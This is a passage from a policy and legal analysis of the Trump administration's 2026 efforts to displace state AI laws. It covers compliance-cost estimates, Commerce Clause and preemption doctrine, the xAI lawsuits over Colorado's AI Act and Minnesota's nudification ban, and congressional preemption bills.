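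A company can often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as with California's car standards. Crenshaw and Richards themselves say that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". Adding up the cost of all fifty states' laws would then count the same work many times. For other duties, a company can vary the product by location, for instance by showing a disclosure only to users in Utah. Kevin Lee, a law professor writing for Bloomberg Government, gave no figures for AI but expects software to handle much of this, as it did for online sellers who had said they couldn't calculate sales tax for thousands of places.

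Following the strictest rule works only if the laws set different levels of the same requirement. National Law Review's *The Fragmentation Problem* (2025) argues that they often don't, because Colorado's act concerned discriminatory effects, Texas's concerns intent, and Utah's requires disclosures. Complying with one of these laws may not help a company comply with the others.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a start-up operates in ten states, each with an AI law that imposes ten duties, and each duty costs $3,000 a year to meet. Complying with one law costs $30,000 a year. If the laws share no duties, complying with all ten costs $300,000 a year.

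Now suppose that eight of the ten duties are the same in every state, so the start-up does that work once, for $24,000. The two duties that differ cost $6,000 in each state, or $60,000 altogether. The total is $84,000, less than a third of the original cost.

| Share of duties in common | One law | Ten laws | Fifty laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $165,000 | $765,000 |
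| 80% | $30,000 | $84,000 | $324,000 |
| All | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The table partly supports the task force's defenders, because even with 80% overlap, fifty laws would cost almost eleven times as much as one. Repeating shared duties also costs something. If filing the same work in each additional state added 10% of its original cost, the ten-state total would rise from $84,000 to $105,600.

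Nobody has measured the real percentage, but it clearly varies by subject. The laws on the most powerful models overlap heavily. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as having the same scope, definitions and core obligations. The main addition is an annual outside audit in Illinois, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

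Chatbot laws matter to more start-ups, and the evidence on them is mixed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* examined 98 bills in 34 states and found that even the definition of a chatbot varied widely. Brennen found, however, that most of the 14 that passed build on the laws California and New York enacted in 2025, though they differ on age checks and parental supervision. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states". The group meant that a bad bill could spread, but copied bills are also cheaper to comply with than original ones.

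### Cost, innovation and lawsuits

The California estimate makes it plausible that a single broad law could cost a small company tens of thousands of dollars, a serious sum for a start-up with five employees. The extra cost of complying with laws that differ between states remains unmeasured. On 1 December 2026, CCIA (2026) announced a new report on state AI laws and said that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs", but it gave no figure for the increase.

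The evidence on innovation is weaker. The Colorado Chamber cited a report that the state's AI Act had helped drive technology companies away, but legislators delayed the act until June 2026 and then scaled it back. Companies could only have been reacting to the prospect of the act, which is possible because investors look ahead. A convincing study would compare start-up formation and investment in Colorado after 2024 with those in similar states that passed no such law, and nobody seems to have published one.

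None of these studies tests whether suing states would lower the cost. In the ten-state example, striking down one law saves the start-up $30,000 if the laws have nothing in common. With 80% overlap, it saves only $6,000, because the other nine states still require the shared work. A single federal law as demanding as one state's would save $54,000, and a weaker one would save more. Lawsuits therefore help most against an unusual law, such as Colorado's original act, and least against laws that states have copied from one another.

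Striking down a statute may also leave companies with another set of rules that vary by state. Lee argued that without state AI laws, people harmed by AI would sue under each state's ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and fraud. Juries would decide after the fact what a company should have done, and the company would have had no statute to follow beforehand.

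## Legal arguments and court filings

To have a state AI law struck down, the Justice Department has to show that it conflicts with a federal law or with the Constitution. A judge can't strike down a law just because it is expensive to follow or differs from other states' laws. Bondi's memo put the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption first, and both are hard to use against the AI laws that states have passed.

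### Preemption without an act of Congress

Congress can displace state law by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. It can also do so by implication, when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws or when the state law would defeat Congress's purpose. A federal regulation can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it, and a president's policy can't do so alone.

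The Harvard Law Review essay on the December order starts from this point and adds that courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting an agency displace state regulation in a field the states have long governed, such as consumer protection.

The department has sued states over preemption before, and sometimes won. In 2012 it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down three of the four provisions it had challenged in an Arizona immigration law. But in that case it could rely on a large body of federal immigration statutes, and Congress has passed almost nothing comparable on AI.

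### The dormant Commerce Clause in four cases

A dormant Commerce Clause claim doesn't require a federal statute, which makes it more attractive to the task force. State laws that openly favor local businesses over outsiders almost always fail under the clause, but state AI laws generally don't do this. California's rules apply equally to developers in San Francisco and Austin, so a challenger has to argue that an even-handed law burdens interstate trade too heavily.

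The test for that argument comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, rather than at its existing plant across the California border, so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". If the burden and benefits are close, or nobody can tell which is larger, the state wins. This is a problem for challengers of state AI laws, because researchers have done little to measure what the differences between those laws cost.

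The most helpful precedent for the task force is probably *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), in which a federal trial judge blocked a New York law on sexual material online. Website owners had no good way to tell whether a visitor was in New York, so obeying the law meant changing the site for everybody. David Sacks makes much the same complaint about state AI laws and chatbots. But the judge relied on the limits of 1997 technology, and her decision didn't bind other courts.

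*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is much less helpful to the task force. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices refused to hold the law invalid merely because it changed how people farm in other states. Supporters of the task force complain that California's size lets it write AI rules for the whole country, the same complaint that the pork farmers made in their unsuccessful case.

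The justices split over how to apply *Pike*. Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges can't weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. Four justices would have let the farmers try to prove that the burden was excessive.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes some pornography sites check their visitors' ages, and acknowledged that the internet had changed a great deal since the Court's rulings of the 1990s and early 2000s. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this observation to AI and concludes that *Pataki* no longer has a factual basis, because companies can now locate users, verify who they are and switch features on or off by state. This inference is reasonable, but the justices didn't draw it. *Paxton* was a free-speech case and decided nothing about interstate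 commerce.

The inference also fits some AI laws better than others. A company can show a notice to users in Utah and not in Nevada, or stop its image editor from undressing people for users in Minnesota. It can't sensibly train a different model for each state, and anyone in the country can read a safety plan that it publishes to satisfy California. If *Pataki* still helps the task force at all, it helps against laws on how companies develop models, though *Pork Producers* would be a serious obstacle even there.

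### The legal cases against and for the task force

The essay mainly objects that the order treats variation among state laws as an injury in itself. Under *Pike*, a challenger needs evidence about a particular law, including how it burdens out-of-state companies, how it benefits the state, and why those companies can't comply state by state. The essay finds little sign that existing AI laws would fail this test, because they treat local and out-of-state firms alike and deal with subjects that states have always handled. It also makes the same objection as Representative Doris Matsui to the threat over federal grants, and adds that grant conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to.

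The essay is less convincing when it calls the federal campaign "executive-led nullification" that bypasses the usual process. Like the critics who spoke of a power grab, it gives little weight to the fact that judges decide each case. Its own reading of the precedents suggests that judges would often rule for the states.

Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz probably made the fullest legal argument on the other side, four months before the task force was created. They complain that many state AI bills cost other states far more than they benefit the home state, which in effect means that the bills would fail the *Pike* test. This argument is more promising than their essay implies, because four justices in *Pork Producers* would have let a similar claim proceed. But nobody has yet produced the figures on costs and benefits that it needs. The argument is also weaker against safety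 laws than against most others. If California's SB 53 made a disaster less likely, people in Ohio would be safer too, and it would be odd to count the law's costs to them but ignore its benefits.

### Free speech and forced disclosure

The First Amendment may provide stronger grounds for challenging the California and New York safety laws, which mostly require companies to publish or report things, because it limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts give states considerable leeway to require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but much less to require them to express an opinion.

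Musk's social media company, X, won a case on this distinction in 2024. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state probably couldn't make platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because those reports would express the company's views. A developer could make the same argument about SB 53, since estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is partly a matter of judgment. A company would find it harder to object to reporting a safety incident, which is closer to plain fact.

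xAI has been testing a similar argument. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's client alert, the trial court refused to block the law, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit by late April.

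Winning on free speech grounds would do little to support a single set of national AI rules. A federal disclosure law would face the same objection, as would the disclosure standard that the December order told the FCC to consider adopting.

### Two known cases, both started by xAI

By early December 2026, almost eleven months after Bondi created the task force, the Justice Department was publicly known to have taken part in two lawsuits against state AI laws. It joined one in Colorado and filed a statement of interest in another in Minnesota. The true number could be slightly higher, because a statement of interest in an obscure case may attract no press coverage. The department wasn't known to have brought any suit of its own.

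It is also unclear whether the task force produced either filing. The Justice Department (2026) announced the Colorado intervention without mentioning the task force, and didn't respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work. The Minnesota filing cites the December order, as Raw Story reported, but news accounts don't attribute the filing to the task force.

The department also helped xAI in a third case, which isn't included in the count because it concerns a federal law. The NAACP, a civil rights group, had sued xAI in April, alleging that it was running dozens of gas turbines at a Mississippi data center without the permit required by the Clean Air Act. In June the department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Stanley Woodward, who as associate attorney general is the task force's vice chair, said that enforcing federal law is ultimately a job for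 the executive branch, "not private interest groups" (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

Critics who accused the department of working for Trump's donors can point to three cases in which it helped Musk's company, a pattern that is harder to explain away than two cases were. In Mississippi, the department sided with the state, which had decided that xAI needed no permit, rather than trying to remove a state rule. But its argument about national security and American AI would also apply to other companies' data centers.

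### Colorado: from lawsuit to repeal

xAI sued Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, on 9 April 2026, less than twelve weeks before the state's AI Act was due to take effect. The company made four claims, which Cooper and colleagues summarize. It said that the act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce, and was too vague in key places. It also said that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the Fourteenth Amendment that limits how far a state may treat people differently by race or sex.

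The department moved to join the suit on 24 April, raising only the equal-protection claim. The reason may have been practical, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the US attorney general to intervene in equal-protection cases that he or she certifies as important to the public. No such provision covers claims under the dormant Commerce Clause.

The department argued that Colorado's act "compels discrimination". Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The act could make the lender or the model's developer liable if they hadn't taken reasonable care to avoid an unlawful gap. They might respond by setting a lower bar for women, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. In the department's view, a state that pushes companies to do this violates the Constitution.

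But the lender could instead collect better data, or drop a factor that predicts repayment poorly and counts against women, and then apply the new model to everyone. The department's argument works only if the act in practice forces companies to use different standards for different groups, or if the courts decide that changing a neutral rule to shrink a gap between groups is also discrimination. The second theory would expose federal employment law to the same challenge, since that law has made employers liable for some unintentional disparities since 1971.

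The department also argued that the act "authorizes discrimination" because it exempted systems whose only purpose is to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the objection is about justification, because a state needs a very good reason to allow different treatment by race. This is the narrower argument and looks easier to win, but winning it might not have achieved much, because a court could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the act in place.

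Administration officials publicly presented the case as a fight over ideology. "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI," Sacks wrote in an X post that Axios quoted. Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security and must be stopped". Harmeet Dhillon appeared on the conservative channel Newsmax within hours, according to the Colorado site Rocky Mountain Voice, and wrote that the state had exempted discrimination for "good purposes".

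Colorado's officials offered little resistance. Weiser's office declined to comment to Axios. On the day of the intervention, Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the court to pause the case, because the legislature might replace the act before its session ended in mid-May. In the motion, which StateScoop quoted, he said he didn't intend to enforce the act or any replacement until his office had finished writing rules for it.

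Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session, and it does not limit the protection to xAI.

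Rocky Mountain Voice called Weiser "a defendant who stopped defending", but by September 2026 he had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*, a list his office keeps. He conceded nothing about whether the act was constitutional, though he was being asked to defend a law he had wanted changed. Cooper and colleagues note that he and Governor Jared Polis had both expressed reservations about it, warning that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" made it harder to build a strong technology sector. Colorado's own Democrats had thus made the best-known argument for the task force, and the department left that argument out of its complaint against them.

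When Chung issued his order, the legislative session had about two weeks left and nobody had formally introduced a bill to revise the act. Brianna Titone, a Democratic state representative who had co-sponsored the original act, still expected a rewrite to pass in time. She told Bloomberg Government that leaving it until the end was "par for the course" (*Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026).

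It is doubtful that the department can take credit for the rewrite. A law firm's article in the National Law Review attributed the effort to replace the act partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The December order had singled out the act, so some legislators may well have wanted to replace it for that reason. But Polis had called for changes since he signed it in 2024, the legislature had already delayed it, and he published his proposal for a replacement in March, before xAI sued. The department's intervention came too late to have started the rewrite. If it had any effect, it probably made failure look riskier to those already negotiating. The agreed pause made failure look less risky, because nothing drastic would happen on 30 June if they missed the deadline.

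The new act is narrower. Polis's March proposal dropped the bias audits and the detailed plans for reducing bias, and relied mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC concluded in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that SB 26-189 removed many of the disputed provisions, which "may make some or all of the claims moot", leaving the court nothing to decide on them. EPIC, which supports state regulation, was unhappy with both Polis and Trump, noting that the governor had publicly backed the proposed ten-year moratorium.

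The lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the law it challenged. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as still open on 8 October, with enforcement suspended. Weiser's office published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. If the state adopted final rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January 2027 to ask for an injunction, and could amend its complaint to challenge the new act. No court has ruled on any of xAI's claims or the Justice Department's.

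Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reminded privacy lawyers in November that SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. But under Chung's order, Weiser's office can't penalize violations until two weeks after a ruling that may be months away. Business groups wanted something more dependable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing the rules before applying them. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". He also raised the patchwork complaint in this letter about drafting, objecting that some of the rules differed unnecessarily from federal law and from other states' rules.

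### Minnesota: the ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's legislature passed HF 1606 almost unanimously, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. The law bars companies from letting users of their websites, apps or other software turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude. Each unlawful access, download or use can cost a company up to $500,000.

xAI had reason to worry about penalties of that size. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after xAI added a photo-editing feature in December 2025, about 23,000 of them showing children.

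xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July, five days before the state's ban on AI "nudification" took effect. Its complaint relied on the First Amendment alone and called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" (Cortright, *xAI Argues Minnesota's Ban on 'Nudification' Violates the First Amendment*, 2026). Some people with no sympathy for xAI agreed that the law was badly drafted. Mike Masnick, who had ridiculed headlines about Trump "blocking" state laws, wrote in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law had "real problems" and wasn't narrowly tailored. Ellison's office maintained that the law was narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026).

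On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue an emergency order. He wrote that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed, which a company facing immediate harm would not have done.

The department filed its statement of interest on 18 August, the day before a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction. It said federal law deals more narrowly with many of the harms HF 1606 covers. The Take It Down Act, for instance, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid complaint. Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" includes the inner thigh and the breast, so the department argued that the state's ban would cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The filing resembled the administration's general case against state AI laws, warning about a patchwork and about "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". But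 the department didn't explicitly ask Frank to grant the injunction (Gil, 2026, *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*).

The swimming pool example is a fair criticism of the drafting and supports xAI's claim that Minnesota's law forbids harmless speech, but it is a weak argument for preemption. A state may usually go further than Congress, unless Congress meant its law to be the limit. The two laws also apply at different stages. A platform can refuse to generate such images, as Minnesota requires, and also delete them within 48 hours of a complaint, as federal law requires.

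At the hearing on 19 August, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, asked for exceptions for consent, art and parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he said. Janine Kimble, representing the state, replied that xAI's own rules against such images meant little if users could still make them. Ellison asked the court to dismiss the case the same day, and in his motion he accused xAI of creating "an unparalleled marketplace for digital sexual violence".

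Frank denied the injunction on 4 September, relying mostly on xAI's delay and finding that the company faced no irreparable harm. He also decided "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He wrote that the ban was "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". xAI appealed the same day, but the state can enforce the law in the meantime, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

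Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department too. It was a political defeat, since the department had backed the losing side in a case about fake pornography, but it settled very little legally. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a lawyer's log of the case, Frank didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim. The appeals court could still find the law too broad, and a company that sued promptly over a similar law in another state might do better.

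### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

The administration also tried to displace state laws through the FTC's proposed policy statement, which Sequeira described in July as a move against state AI laws "over ideology". The proposed statement applies the December order's theory about deception to laws like Colorado's original act. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC isn't known to have adopted a final version since.

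Even a final policy statement would probably carry little weight in court. It would explain how the agency interprets its own statute, but it would not be a regulation, so it wouldn't satisfy the memo's requirement of "existing Federal regulations". In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

Another problem with the theory is that a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead customers. A lender that adjusts its model to reduce unequal effects, and says so, isn't misleading anyone. It can therefore obey both the state's rule and the FTC Act, which leaves a court no obvious conflict on which to base preemption. The statement could still be useful for the task force to quote in a brief.

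### What became of the patchwork argument

At the launch, Bondi justified the task force by citing the cost of fifty sets of rules. That argument has played a small part in court.

| Argument | Bondi's memo, January 2026 | Department in Colorado, April | Department in Minnesota, August | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on interstate commerce | Yes, backed by the patchwork argument | Not made | A warning about a patchwork | Claimed in Colorado |
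| Conflict with federal law | Yes, with "existing" regulations | Not made | The state law is broader than federal ones | Not claimed |
| Equal protection | Only as "otherwise unlawful" | The sole ground | Not reported | Claimed in Colorado |
| Free speech | Only as "otherwise unlawful" | Not in its announcement | Not reported | Claimed in both states |

The department's complaint in Colorado doesn't mention effects on other states, as Cooper and colleagues pointed out. In Minnesota, the department did warn of a patchwork of state laws, but xAI had made no claim about interstate commerce in that case, so Frank had no reason to rule on the point.

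The department may have left the Commerce Clause argument to xAI in Colorado because the company was already making it. It may also have judged the argument weak after *Pork Producers*, or found that it couldn't prove the costs. One of the administration's two original complaints about Colorado concerned ideological bias, which is easy to frame as an equal-protection claim. That complaint also fits the department's wider campaign against diversity programs, and LexisNexis (2026) treated the filing as part of that campaign.

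The department's choice of argument limits what it can win. A ruling that Colorado's original act violated equal protection would have threatened other laws against unintentional discrimination by AI systems, but not state laws on chatbots, deepfakes or safety plans. A start-up selling nationwide would still have had to follow those laws.

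## Votes in Congress and laws in the states

Congress could replace the states' AI rules with a single national set, which the Justice Department's lawsuits can't do. Its members tried several times between May 2025 and December 2026 but enacted nothing.

### The 99–1 vote of July 2025

The Senate's 99–1 vote, which critics of the task force often cite as proof that Congress had rejected preemption, was on something narrower. The House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senate Republicans were passing the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. To get around this rule, Senator Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition of funding. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explained that states would have had to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for additional BEAD broadband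 funds. The December order later used the broadband program in a similar way.

Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a weaker version that would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws, but she abandoned the deal during the final night of voting. In a statement that MeriTalk published, she said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's online safety and privacy. Cruz then voted with her to remove the provision he had championed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

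The result therefore exaggerates how united the senators were. Two of the 99 had recently been willing to accept a five-year pause, and once their deal collapsed, nobody had much to gain by defending a provision that was about to fail. Republican leaders also had reason to drop anything that might lose them a vote, since the budget bill passed only 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie.

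Even so, the opposition was broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks as politically different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. But they opposed a freeze on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. Blackburn did not say in her statement how she would vote on a federal standard that preempted state laws, which Congress discussed for much of 2026.

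### The defense bill and Markey's bill

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defense bill, with the backing of David Sacks. On 2 December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The AI policy newsletter Transformer noted in *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* that Scalise had pushed for the provision himself. No member had to vote on it, so the episode shows that party leaders doubted they could pass the provision, but not how close they were to passing it.

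Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri celebrated the decision, calling preemption "a terrible provision" in a post that Quartz quoted. Ten days later, he and most other Republican opponents of the moratorium had said nothing about Trump's order.

A vote on Markey's States' Right to Regulate AI Act would have forced these Republicans to take a side. The bill would bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out the December order, which would presumably stop the task force's work. Markey also filed it as an amendment to a spending package, according to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day Markey introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 3557* (2026) listed no further action as of late April 2026. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and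 it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Only eleven senators, including Markey, sponsored the bill, although 99 had voted against the moratorium five months earlier. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, who had sponsored the July amendment with Markey, did not join him. That is weak evidence of opposition, because senators sometimes vote for bills they haven't sponsored, and few sponsor one that has no chance. Still, Republicans who had voted against freezing state laws made no visible effort to stop the administration from challenging those laws in court.

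### A national law with preemption

Some technology lobbyists doubted that Sacks was serious about a workable bill even before the White House sent Congress its framework in March 2026. The White House was sidelining Republican lawmakers whom these lobbyists trusted to find a compromise, according to a Politico report that Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* described in February.

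On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

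The draft's three-year preemption would have affected far fewer laws than the 2025 moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed the laws that Trahan's office expected it to displace. They included AB 2013, the California training data law that xAI was fighting in court, and part of a separate California law on marking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption.

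In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Large developers would have had a single set of rules, but not obviously lighter ones, since the draft defined catastrophic risk much as California does. State attorneys general could have enforced the rules.

Critics wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would set a "federal ceiling". The law professor Zephyr Teachout called it "an incredibly broad preemption regime" in remarks reported in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed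 for the most powerful models, but judged it harmful overall as written because of its preemption.

The draft's supporters could reply that a federal minimum standard would leave companies facing differing state laws, since they would have to meet the minimum in states that had no rule and keep doing their existing paperwork in the others.

More than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress on 16 June asking members to remove preemption from the plan. The signers included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They made up under 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the near-even party split is more significant than the total. Trahan also faced pressure in Massachusetts, where Carson's group bought advertisements against preemption and a state senator warned her that the plan could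 gut the state's consumer protections. Democrats in Congress were divided between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

### How the bills changed by December

Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their plan as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after seven weeks of feedback. According to Capitol Releases, they had narrowed its preemption of state laws but kept a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, praised the bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" in a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Some House Democrats had accepted the administration's main complaint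 about state laws while proposing to regulate companies much more than the administration had wanted in December.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

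By early December the leading proposals had dropped this approach to the states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer measures, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

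The bills would treat companies differently. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

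A bill that leaves stronger state laws in place may have a harder time winning Republican votes. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. After the midterms, Democrats will control which bills reach the floor, but Trump could veto a bill that lets states pass stronger laws.

| Date | Federal measure | Treatment of state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
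|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | A pause tied to BEAD money | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the defense bill | Would have blocked state laws | Leaders left it out without a vote |
| December 2025 | States' Right to Regulate AI Act | Would stop spending on the December order | Not passed |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress to preempt | Congress hasn't enacted it |
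| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year bar on laws about model development | Sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Uniform standard on catastrophic risk | Trahan has revised it |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Would override state laws | Not passed |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws survive | Pending |

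### Whether the threat made states back down

Jeff Nesbit and other critics predicted that the task force would scare states out of regulating AI, even if it lost in court. If they were right, states should have passed fewer or weaker AI laws in 2026 than in 2025, and the states it was most likely to sue should have pulled back the most.

The national totals can't settle this. Brennen's count of new AI laws by midyear fell by about a tenth from 2025 to 2026, but much of the drop could be because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years. Legislators elsewhere were not obviously waiting for the federal government. In early March, days before the Commerce Department's list was due, legislators in Utah, Oregon, Washington and Florida were pushing major AI bills toward passage, according to The Framework Newsletter (2026). Individual bills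 are more informative, because reporters sometimes found out who had asked for changes.

**California** was an obvious target for the task force but kept passing AI laws. After passing SB 53 in 2025, it took up the question of who should check AI companies' work in 2026. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate and regulate independent organizations that assess the risks of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for the assessors, so SB 813 may not give anyone much to sue over for a while. On 10 September Newsom signed laws that require companies to assess risks before launching new chatbots and set fines of up to $1 million per child for harm to children.

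Newsom had vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024, before the task force existed. He was also a likely presidential candidate with little to lose among Democrats by defying Trump, so his behavior is poor evidence of how a governor in a weaker position would act.

**Illinois**, which restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025, went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, a safety law for the most powerful models. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) described the act as bipartisan and the strongest American framework of its kind so far. The act's main addition is the outside audit, and the administration has since moved toward it. According to Hashim and colleagues, its Super Intelligence Force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That makes it harder for the administration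 to call the Illinois requirement unreasonable in principle.

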